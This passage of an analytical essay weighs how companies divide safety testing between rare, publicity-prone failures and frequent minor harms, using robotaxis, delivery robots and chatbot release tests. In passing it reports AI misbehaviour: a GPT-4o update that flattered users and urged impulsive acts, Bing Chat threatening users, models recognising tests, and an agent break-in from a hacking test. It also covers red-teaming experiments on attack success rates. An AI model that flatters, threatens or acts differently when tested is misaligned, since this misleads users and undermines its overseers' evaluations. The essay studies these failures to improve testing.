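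That result is less decisive than it seems, because the modeled cars were better than the average driver from the start, and users of the model choose how fast the cars improve and are adopted. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, which was developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.

The early scenario also assumes that a crash doesn't interrupt adoption. Kalra said that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", with potentially the greatest loss of life of all. If a crash in the early 2020s had kept the cars off the roads until 2040, the outcome would have been much like the cautious scenario, with about 520,000 more deaths. Even a 1% chance of this would mean 5,200 expected deaths, far more than the crash itself could cause. Kalra concluded that the right time to launch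 was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

The model dates from 2017, when RAND expected people to buy these cars for themselves. Companies have instead run them as taxis, and the largest fleet, Waymo's, had fewer than 4,500 vehicles in November 2026. RAND also expected small fleets to improve slowly, but Waymo reports about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers after only 127 million miles, roughly one 25,000th of what Americans drive in a year. Most of those miles were on city streets, so the comparison is incomplete. It still suggests that cars can become much safer than people before millions of them are on the road, which makes a delay less damaging than RAND thought. But if the cars are already that safe, a ban does more harm for each mile it returns to human drivers than it would if the cars were only 10% better.

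No backlash has yet halted the industry. Cruise disappeared while Waymo expanded, and California has closed its freeways to Waymo but left the city streets open. If the freeway ban means that people drive 10 million miles a year that Waymo would have driven, the average American death rate implies about 0.1 extra deaths a year, assuming Waymo's cars would have killed nobody. That may exceed the direct harm of the incidents behind the ban, which injured no one, but the ban also protects road workers from a fault that Waymo had not fixed. A long, nationwide ban could harm the public far more than the crash that caused it, though the narrow restrictions that regulators have mostly imposed may do very little harm.

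### Whether testing makes the failure rarer

Ordinary trials rarely reveal failures of this kind. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier RAND research, which found that companies would need decades or longer to prove a car safe by driving it in real traffic before release.

Testers can stage a rare event instead of waiting for it. Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and testers would probably have discovered this in an afternoon using a dummy with a bicycle on a closed track.

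It is much harder to confirm that a fix has worked. Suppose a software change is meant to cut entrapments from one every five years to one every 50, and the company then sees none for five years. The chance of this is about 90% (e^(−0.1)) if the fix worked, but still about 37% (e^(−1)) if it did nothing. The company would have to rely on repeated staged tests, which cover only the situations its staff thought of.

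Testing the software also can't prevent the part of a backlash that comes from how managers behave afterwards. Every fine Cruise paid was for its account of the accident. A company can rehearse its response, for example by practising how quickly it could give regulators complete footage, but this tests people and procedures rather than the software.

### When the restriction is a good rule

Backlashes sometimes produce rules that the public should want. The thalidomide disaster helped bring in informed consent for drug trials, and Robert Williams's arrest led Detroit to stop basing lineups on facial recognition matches. Kuran and Sunstein worry about the harm availability cascades can do, but they say that campaigns to start them often bring benefits by overcoming "public torpor". A company that prevents every accident of this kind may also prevent the reforms that would have followed.

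The formula can allow for this, because C is negative when a restriction does more good than harm. If cars making the same deliveries would do harm equal to only 1,000 minor injuries a year, banning the robots would reduce harm to the public by 1,020. The net harm from an entrapment would then be 100 − 0.4 × 1,020 = −308, so the public would benefit overall if a robot pinned somebody to the pavement.

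No decent company would act on that result, and it doesn't need to. If it knows that cars are safer, it can get the benefit without the injury by withdrawing the robots or asking the council for a stricter rule. When deciding how much to test, the company should therefore count the full harm of a bad restriction, but give a good restriction no weight and never treat it as a reason to test less.

Kuran and Sunstein would rather improve the government's response to an incident than rely on preventing the incident. They propose insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and giving people an easily accessible scientific database on risks. These reforms would reduce the harm from overreaction to any accident, including those that no tester foresaw. But a company choosing its tests for next month can't wait for them.

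### When the company counts its own losses

The person who estimates C usually works for the company the restriction would hurt. General Motors lost billions on Cruise, but people in San Francisco could still ride in a Waymo. Most of the loss fell on shareholders and employees, and a competitor gained part of it. Those losses matter to the people who bear them, but they aren't evidence that the streets became more dangerous.

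Companies also have a reason to describe any restriction as a mistake. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. A developer could similarly present every proposed rule as an overreaction and count its own lost sales as the cost. One safeguard is to calculate C as if a competitor would take over the customers, which removes most of the private loss but still counts any harm to the public.

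The company's loss can also be smaller than everybody else's. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer would bear only part of that damage, so each has too little incentive to prevent it. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and the paper proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that proposal. A developer that considers only its own losses may spend too much on avoiding embarrassments that affect only itself and too little on avoiding accidents that would also turn people against its competitors.

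### Losing the signal

The city can learn something about every robot in the fleet from an entrapment. Suppose the robots can't reliably recognise people on the ground, and the company adds a sensor that makes a robot back away after pressing against something for two seconds. Entrapments stop, but the robots still run into people who are sitting on the kerb or kneeling to tie a shoe. Because the most visible symptom has gone, people outside the company have lost their best chance of discovering the fault.

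Casper and colleagues report that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly harmful statements about a group of people. The models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different groups. A subtle bias, such as a slightly colder tone across a million answers, will not start a scandal the way an offensive answer might.

Casper and colleagues also describe Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on how its technical and management decisions had led to it, so other developers learned that such failures were possible but not how to avoid them.

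It is right to prevent robots from trapping people, even if regulators would learn from the incidents. Testing to prevent a backlash is objectionable when a company hides a failure or treats only its symptom. A company that finds the entrapment in a test can look for the cause, check whether the same cause produces bumps, and report what it found. If it does all three, the public gets the information without anyone being injured. But few laws require companies to report their own test results, and California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents.

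### Whose injuries make the news

Allocating testing by likely backlash gives more protection to people whose injuries attract attention. Chatbot laws followed the deaths of two American teenagers whose parents campaigned in public, while the death of the Belgian man whose name was never published led to no new law. If two groups suffer equal harm but newspapers cover only one, b is higher for that group, so it gets more testing under the formula.

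Testers may have the same blind spots. Casper and colleagues note that a few countries produce most AI research, and that Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender. In India, caste, religion and 22 official languages also matter. A developer that relies on American newspapers to anticipate the next scandal will probably miss Tamil outputs that humiliate lower-caste users.

Some unequal attention is defensible. Most people think a child deserves more protection than an adult who knowingly takes a risk, and Sunstein, who generally prefers to follow the statistics, agrees that dangers faced mainly by children can deserve special attention. It is much harder to defend giving less weight to people who can't afford a lawyer or who speak a language that reporters don't. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because a backlash does the same damage whatever caused the anger. A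 developer can at least set h without considering publicity, so that an injury of a given severity counts equally whoever suffers it.

### Expected harm or public concern

So far, public anger has mattered only because it can lead to restrictions. Slovic and others give it weight for its own sake.

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared how the public and its own experts ranked health risks. The public's top five included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated as a high concern. Indoor radon came near the bottom of the public's list, but the experts rated it high. The agency found that its policies and budgets seemed to follow the public's ranking.

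Slovic thought the public had good reasons for its reactions. Experts tend to count deaths, while other people also react to how dreaded or unfamiliar a hazard is, whether it is unfairly distributed, and whether it threatens future generations. Slovic called this a "rival rationality" that experts should respect. On this view, a resident who fears the robot's rare entrapment more than its 2,000 bumps may understand the figures and still object to a machine that can hold somebody down.

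Sunstein accepted that such features matter but doubted that they explained the disagreement. Slovic's team chose the features and asked people to rate hazards on them. People will give bad ratings to things they already fear, so the ratings don't show where the fear came from. Some rankings also fit the theory badly. Out of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, though both are voluntary. They ranked pesticides 7th and X-rays 30th.

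Sunstein suspected that people often had the facts wrong. Part of the evidence was the 1978 study of causes of death, and Pachur's reanalysis has since weakened the claim that people exaggerate dramatic deaths in particular. Sunstein's other explanation, from the political scientist Howard Margolis, was that people may see a product's risks and overlook its benefits. That explanation has held up better. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the danger was small. Many changed their minds after the work closed the schools for weeks. Similarly, residents who watch a video of an entrapment may forget that cars would replace the robots.

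The dispute sharpened a few years later. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) argued that people's fears express their cultural values, so expert cost-benefit analysis keeps their ideas of a good society out of the law. *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) replied that this "cultural cognition" was itself a product of limited human reasoning. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) maintained that a democracy can't simply dismiss public perceptions of risk as blunders.

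Both sides could accept that a developer should consider the consequences of a backlash. A ban that causes deaths adds to expected harm, which Sunstein wants regulators to reduce, and Slovic had urged analysts since 1984 to model the events that follow an accident. The two sides would disagree about the ban itself. Testing that prevents entrapments would satisfy residents who object only to that danger, but it would not address the objection of residents who dislike companies taking over the pavement and for whom an accident would merely be an occasion to say so.

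Sunstein wanted policy to include people's values if these "can survive a process of reflection", which suggests a way to find out. The company, or preferably the city, could tell a sample of residents how often each failure happens, how badly it hurts people and what would replace the robots. If residents still cared more about one entrapment than about 100 minor injuries, the extra concern would be a value, and h should rise to reflect it. If they no longer did, the extra concern was probably a mistake about the facts.

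### How regulators weigh large accidents and public concern

Some regulators formally give large accidents extra weight. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants was that accidents killing N or more people should happen no more than 0.001/N² times a year, for N of at least 10. Accidents killing 10 or more people could happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those killing 100 or more at most once in 10 million. Accidents with ten times the death toll had to be 100 times as rare, which corresponds to α = 2 in the N^α formulas. Local authorities could allow higher risks if they justified them. Since 2024, Dutch planning law has relied mainly on zones around hazardous sites where people indoors may need extra protection.

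Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Its inspectors extended this into a line on which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be only ten times as rare. The British line therefore gives large accidents much less extra weight than the Dutch one.

Neither rule would affect the delivery robot, which can trap only one person at a time. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also describes a broader category, societal concerns, which covers hazards that could provoke a social and political response, often because they threaten children or because some people bear the risk while others benefit. HSE warns that an accident of this kind can destroy trust in the company, the regulator and the government even when the precautions were very good. It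 considers such cases one at a time, mainly by comparing the resources needed to control the hazard with the total damage to society. That is close to counting C as well as h. HSE still publishes the document as the approach its inspectors use.

In practice, HSE has been cautious about turning concern into numbers. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of chemical sites how to judge whether a company had reduced its risks as far as was reasonably practicable. The guidance counted public outcry and political reaction as part of societal concern, but HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce risks that were purely societal. HSE also came to prefer expected deaths as its measure, because research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents.

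HSE also allowed for caution by requiring a company to adopt a safety measure unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2008 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million, and the guidance mentions ten as a suggested upper limit for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that limit, a company would have to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one expected death. Inspectors could demand a higher ratio near hospitals or large numbers of children because the people there are physically more vulnerable and harder to evacuate, a reason that doesn't depend on press coverage.

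Such a limit would stop a company from using an enormous guess about a backlash to outweigh every other harm. If the robot company counted each entrapment at ten times its direct harm, the yearly total for entrapments would rise from 20 minor injuries to 200, which is still a tenth of the harm from bumps.

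## How to divide testing between vivid and frequent harms

A cap on the weight of public concern still leaves a company to decide what its testers should do next year. That depends on how bad each failure is and on how far testing would reduce it, because a year spent on a terrible failure that testing can't make rarer achieves nothing. If the public's loss from a restriction counts at all, the value of a test is

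fall in the failure's yearly rate × (h + q × R).

h is the direct harm of one failure, q is the chance that one incident brings a restriction, and R is the restriction's net cost to the public. q covers fewer outcomes than b, the chance of a backlash, because a backlash can also end in a lawsuit or in the company withdrawing the product.

Suppose that one team, working for a year, could halve either of the delivery robots' failures but not both. Halving the bumps would save 1,000 minor injuries a year. Halving the entrapments would cut them from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, which saves only 10 in direct harm. But if q is 0.5 and R is 30,000 minor injuries, the value is

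0.1 × (100 + 0.5 × 30,000) = 1,510,

and the team should work on entrapments. The two choices are equal when q is 0.33, since 0.1 × (100 + 0.33 × 30,000) = 1,000.

The answer depends heavily on R, and 30,000 is a large value for it. A one-year ban on this company's fleet would harm the public by the equivalent of only 980 minor injuries. To reach 30,000, a ban would have to last about 30 years or cover an industry about 30 times the company's size. An industry-wide ban is conceivable while a technology is new, and the 520,000 extra deaths in the RAND scenario came from a long, nationwide delay. But with R at 980 and q still at 0.5, halving the entrapments is worth only 59 minor injuries, and the team should work on bumps. Even if every entrapment led to a ban, halving them would be worth only 108.

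When the restriction is a good rule, R is negative. If a ban would prevent 1,020 injuries to the public, the formula gives 0.1 × (100 − 510) = −41. The company should then count R as zero, which leaves the 10 injuries of direct harm.

The comparison so far assumes that bumps never lead to a restriction, which undervalues reducing them. If one bump in 100,000 led to a restriction, halving the bumps would be worth 1,000 × (1 + 30,000/100,000) = 1,300, and q for an entrapment would have to exceed 0.43 for halving the entrapments to be worth more. If one bump in 10,000 did, halving the bumps would be worth 4,000, which is more than halving the entrapments would be worth even if every entrapment brought a ban (3,010). California closed its freeways to Waymo after a run of harmless wrong turns, so a team that estimates q only for the dramatic failure will probably spend too much time testing for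 that failure.

Nobody can estimate q precisely, even with good clues from permits and pending bills. But the formula requires only an average, so a manager who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 can use 0.5.

Returns to testing usually diminish, because testers find the easy faults first. Suppose that each further team-year on a failure halves what is left of it. With q at 0.5 and R at 30,000, the savings are:

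| Team-year spent on the failure | Bumps | Entrapments |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,510 |
| Second | 500 | 755 |
| Third | 250 | 378 |

A company with four team-years does best by spending two on each failure, which prevents 3,765 minor injuries a year. Spending all four on entrapments prevents 2,831. So diminishing returns are a reason to divide the work even when the company is sure which failure matters more.

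### What failure-free trials can show

The formula assumes that the team can tell whether a failure has become rarer. This is easy for bumps but close to impossible for entrapments using ordinary trials.

If a failure happens in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Someone who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs a run long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

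(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. If one trial fails, the required n rises to about 4.7/p.

Suppose the robots make a million deliveries a year, with one delivery in 500 ending in a bump and one in 5 million ending in an entrapment. A run of 1,500 deliveries without a bump, about half a day's work for the fleet, gives 95% confidence that bumps happen less than once in 500 deliveries. The same confidence that entrapments happen less than once in 5 million deliveries takes 15 million deliveries without an entrapment, or 15 years. Showing that a fix had halved the entrapment rate would take 30 years. For the same reason, a robotaxi company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

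The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most chatbot tests don't, because they usually cover too few situations, represent ordinary use badly, and look like tests to the model. A perfect score on them is therefore weak evidence about how often a failure will happen after release.

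### Staging, replaying and monitoring

A tester can avoid the 15-year wait by splitting the failure into two parts: a person is on the ground in the robot's path, and the robot then pins them. Suppose the first happens once in 50,000 deliveries and the robot pins one such person in 100, so that one delivery in 5 million ends in an entrapment. A team that stages the first part needs only 300 clean trials to show that the robot pins fewer than one person in 100, and 600 to show fewer than one in 200. These trials would take a few weeks with a dummy in a closed yard.

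The results depend on how closely the staged trials match real conditions. A dummy doesn't grab at the wheel or try to stand up, and a few hundred trials on dry concrete are weak evidence of how the robot behaves on wet leaves. The company also needs an outside figure for how often people lie in a robot's path, because staged trials can't measure that.

Chatbot developers can instead test a new model by replaying real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how. Staff take recent conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. Software then counts the bad answers to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is out, staff repeat the count on live conversations to check the forecast.

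OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and recorded its predictions in advance for one model, GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were much larger. The replays also mostly solved the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

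Replaying conversations suits frequent harms. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, which is close to the rate of the worst chatbot failures. About one ChatGPT message in 2,000 contains some sign of suicidal thinking, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If the model answered one in 100 of those harmfully, the rate over all messages would be about one in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so OpenAI still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for such cases.

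The replays also regenerate one answer at a time from conversations people had with an older model, so they can't show what users will do with a new ability or how months of conversation with the new model will go. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents, using 120,000 sessions from its own employees and a second model that imitates the replies of outside tools. This version predicted more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from its predecessor in most categories. But a forecast built from ordinary office work would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a hacking test.

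Monitoring after release fills some of these gaps because it covers all the exposure. It can also count the near misses that precede rare accidents. If the robots log every contact with a person that lasts more than two seconds, the company might see 40 a year, and it could detect a drop to 20 long before it could detect a change in entrapments. This works only if the near misses share a cause with the accident. Automatic detection is also imprecise, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of its unsafe conversations.

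### Tests that companies added after incidents

OpenAI's published accounts of its release tests show how they changed after things went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. It scored well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. No release test measured flattery, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. A trial that measures what users like is a poor way to catch flattery, since people enjoy being flattered. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public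 promise of "rigorous measurement".

OpenAI then added tests for flattery. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials looked good, and to let volunteers try some models early.

In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI next added tests to its standard set for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis. It already had release tests for suicide and self-harm, so the lawsuit can't have prompted those. It also wrote a new set of difficult long conversations, where it had admitted that its safeguards could weaken. Its researchers had been studying emotional reliance since at least that spring, so the lawsuits probably sped up the new tests.

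Emotional reliance was not rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as showed signs of suicidal planning. Yet OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard release tests only after the publicity.

The new tests exposed large gaps. OpenAI reported that between the August and October versions of GPT-5, acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% in the emotional reliance cases and from 27% to 93% in the mental health cases. On an older test about suicidal intent, the score rose only from 87% to 93%. This fits diminishing returns, since the largest gains came on subjects that the release tests had not covered. But OpenAI had deliberately filled the tests with cases its models handled badly, which lowered the starting scores. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found smaller improvements, 39% to 52%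 fewer undesirable answers, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI kept both subjects in its review of the next model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI said its hardest tests for that model were long conversations in which past models had already given bad answers. These conversations work as regression tests.

In August 2026, five weeks before Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on a new model, included the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. It also reported results from conversations with simulated users who try to draw out harmful replies and adapt to each response. On self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's replies followed the rules, down from 96.7% for the previous model, so the share that broke them tripled.

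OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad answers during trials with real users. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the trials. A million ordinary messages would contain about 500 with signs of suicidal thinking. If the share of harmful answers to them doubled from 1% to 2%, the number of harmful answers would rise from five to ten, which could easily be chance. The decision is also in some tension with the company's 2025 promise about blocking releases. The tests were deliberately harsh, and OpenAI said it would keep monitoring, but a new test protects people only if a bad result can delay a release.

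### What guides testers' choices

Evidence about companies other than OpenAI is thinner. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI considers factors including known past policy problems, new abilities and expected uses when it chooses which areas to red-team. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) go further, writing that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that fit regulations, or that "reflect high-profile public controversies".

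That claim comes from their reading of earlier research. Their own interviews, with 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts, suggest that habit influences what gets tested more than headlines do. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections and usually kept the categories of harm that came with them. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, though Setzer and Raine had talked to chatbots for months. One said that most of the test data concerned illegal suggestions because those seemed the most important and straightforward. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence of what companies do.

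The instructions testers receive affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming and then ran an experiment. They rewrote five real sets of instructions to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions, and had one AI model follow each version to attack five models, including itself. After discarding faulty responses, they had about 20,800 attacks. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not.

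If examples help testers that much, a team that takes all its examples from last year's scandal will probably find mostly similar problems. Naming a notorious danger can also waste effort. On the most heavily guarded model, instructions about physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those that named the making of the poison ricin succeeded 5.3% of the time, probably because the model had already learned to refuse that subject. The attackers in this experiment were machines, and human testers may depend less on the wording. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms that nobody told the testers to look for.

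A company could avoid this by ranking risks before it writes the instructions, but outsiders can't check whether companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. No company published scores for the probability or severity of the risks it had identified. Nine of the 12 monitored two to four kinds of risk, and most didn't explain their choice. All 12 scored 10% or less for having a way to find kinds of risk they hadn't thought of.

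Stelling and colleagues judged only published promises, so some companies may rank risks carefully in private. They also applied a high standard, taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the best company scored 34% overall. And these documents concern disasters such as biological weapons rather than minor injuries. But if the companies publish no probabilities even for their gravest risks, they are unlikely to publish q for an embarrassing chatbot answer.

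### 1,331 incidents involving children

Choosing between vivid and frequent failures may also distract a company from failures that its tests can't detect. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents, mostly from the OECD's monitor, in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, somebody under 18. Two people read each report and assigned it one main cause.

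| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Faults in the model itself | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Most safety tests look for faults in the model, but those faults account for about one incident in seven. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to make nude images of girls in their school. The girls had never used the app, so no test of how it treats its users would have protected them. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues call the mistake ordinary and blame the severity on the procedure, which did not require a person to check the alert before the police responded.

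They also describe how a chatbot can pass every test and still do harm. Testers who judge each reply separately can find nothing wrong, even though the whole conversation makes a child dependent on the chatbot over several weeks. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *Reality Check* that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers and so miss the longer-term effects on people.

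Jiao and colleagues inferred the mismatch from the causes in the table, without running any benchmarks. The two readers agreed only moderately about those causes (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, they disagreed most over neighbouring causes within the same row, such as breaking social norms and breaking regulations, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the finer categories. The counts also depend on what journalists report. Sexual images and the sexual exploitation of children made up a third of the incidents, while slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce a single event to report.

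Testing can also catch "deployment" failures. In one example from the study, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester could have found this in an afternoon by opening such an account. The lesson is to test the whole product together with the people and procedures around it. For the robots, that means rehearsing who answers when a trapped person shouts for help.

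### Policies a company could adopt

The simplest policy is to put testers wherever the formula gives the highest value. This is fine if the company estimates R honestly, but R is the hardest number to check, and staff who fear a scandal will be tempted to raise it until it justifies the tests they already wanted.

Giving each kind of harm a minimum share of testing limits the damage from a bad estimate. If a team-year again halves a failure's rate, half a team-year cuts it by about 29%. The table shows the yearly savings in minor injuries from different ways of dividing one team-year, assuming q is 0.5 and bumps lead to no restrictions.

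| Share on bumps / entrapments | If R is 30,000 | If R is 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% / 50% | 1,470 | 620 |
| 30% / 70% | 1,536 | 421 |
| 0% / 100% | 1,510 | 59 |

A company that believed R was 30,000 and spent all its testing time on entrapments would prevent 59 injuries if R were really 980. Reserving half the time for bumps would prevent 620 in that case, and only 40 fewer than testing for entrapments alone if R were 30,000. With R at 30,000, a 30% minimum for bumps would do slightly better than testing only for entrapments. Reserving time for entrapments would similarly protect a company that ignores R and tests only for bumps.

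The evidence doesn't show that 30% or 50% is the right minimum, and a company with 40 kinds of failure can't reserve 30% for each, so it needs to sort them into a few broad groups. Groups based only on vivid and frequent harms would leave out the people whose injuries get no publicity and the deployment failures that Jiao and colleagues found so often. A company could instead reserve time for tests of the whole product, for users in its less-studied languages, and for failures that appear only in its own records.

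Adding a regression test after every incident takes less work and requires no estimate of q or R. Each test should cover a family of similar situations, because a system can learn to handle the exact case and fail on a similar one. Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 for driving into closed freeway lanes, and they were doing it again in October. Tests also become less useful as models improve. After its models began to score near the top on some of its earlier safety tests, OpenAI replaced those tests with harder ones drawn from real conversations.

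The main fault of this policy is that people tend to count a harm as an incident only if somebody reported it. Over ten years, the robot company might collect a dozen tests for entrapments and viral crashes and none for bumps. It could correct this by also drawing cases from its own records, for example by turning every hundredth bump into a test. OpenAI does something similar for factual errors. One of its test sets consists of conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, few of which would have made the news. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer errors on this set than the model it replaced.

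The company could also publish the ranking it used, listing each kind of failure with its yearly rate, direct harm, q, R and share of testing time. A city council could then see that the case for testing entrapments depends on an R of 30,000 and ask where the number came from. Similarly, Feffer and colleagues want red teams to disclose their instructions, because nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were trying to do.

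Outsiders could check some of the entries. OpenAI can compare the forecasts from its replays with real use after release, and publishing them would let others hold the company to the results. OpenAI also found that outside researchers can make useful forecasts without its private data. Forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The entries for q and R are harder to check, but a company that had to defend them every year would find it awkward to double them after a week of bad press.

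Publishing a precise list of weaknesses would help attackers, so a company would have to describe some failures only in general terms. Its lawyers would also worry that plaintiffs could use the document to show that the company foresaw an accident and gave it 2% of the testing time, though the full list would at least show how many equally worrying failures never happened. A California law, SB 53, already requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own commitments. Developers could include a ranking in those frameworks, but the fines give them a reason to keep the wording vague.
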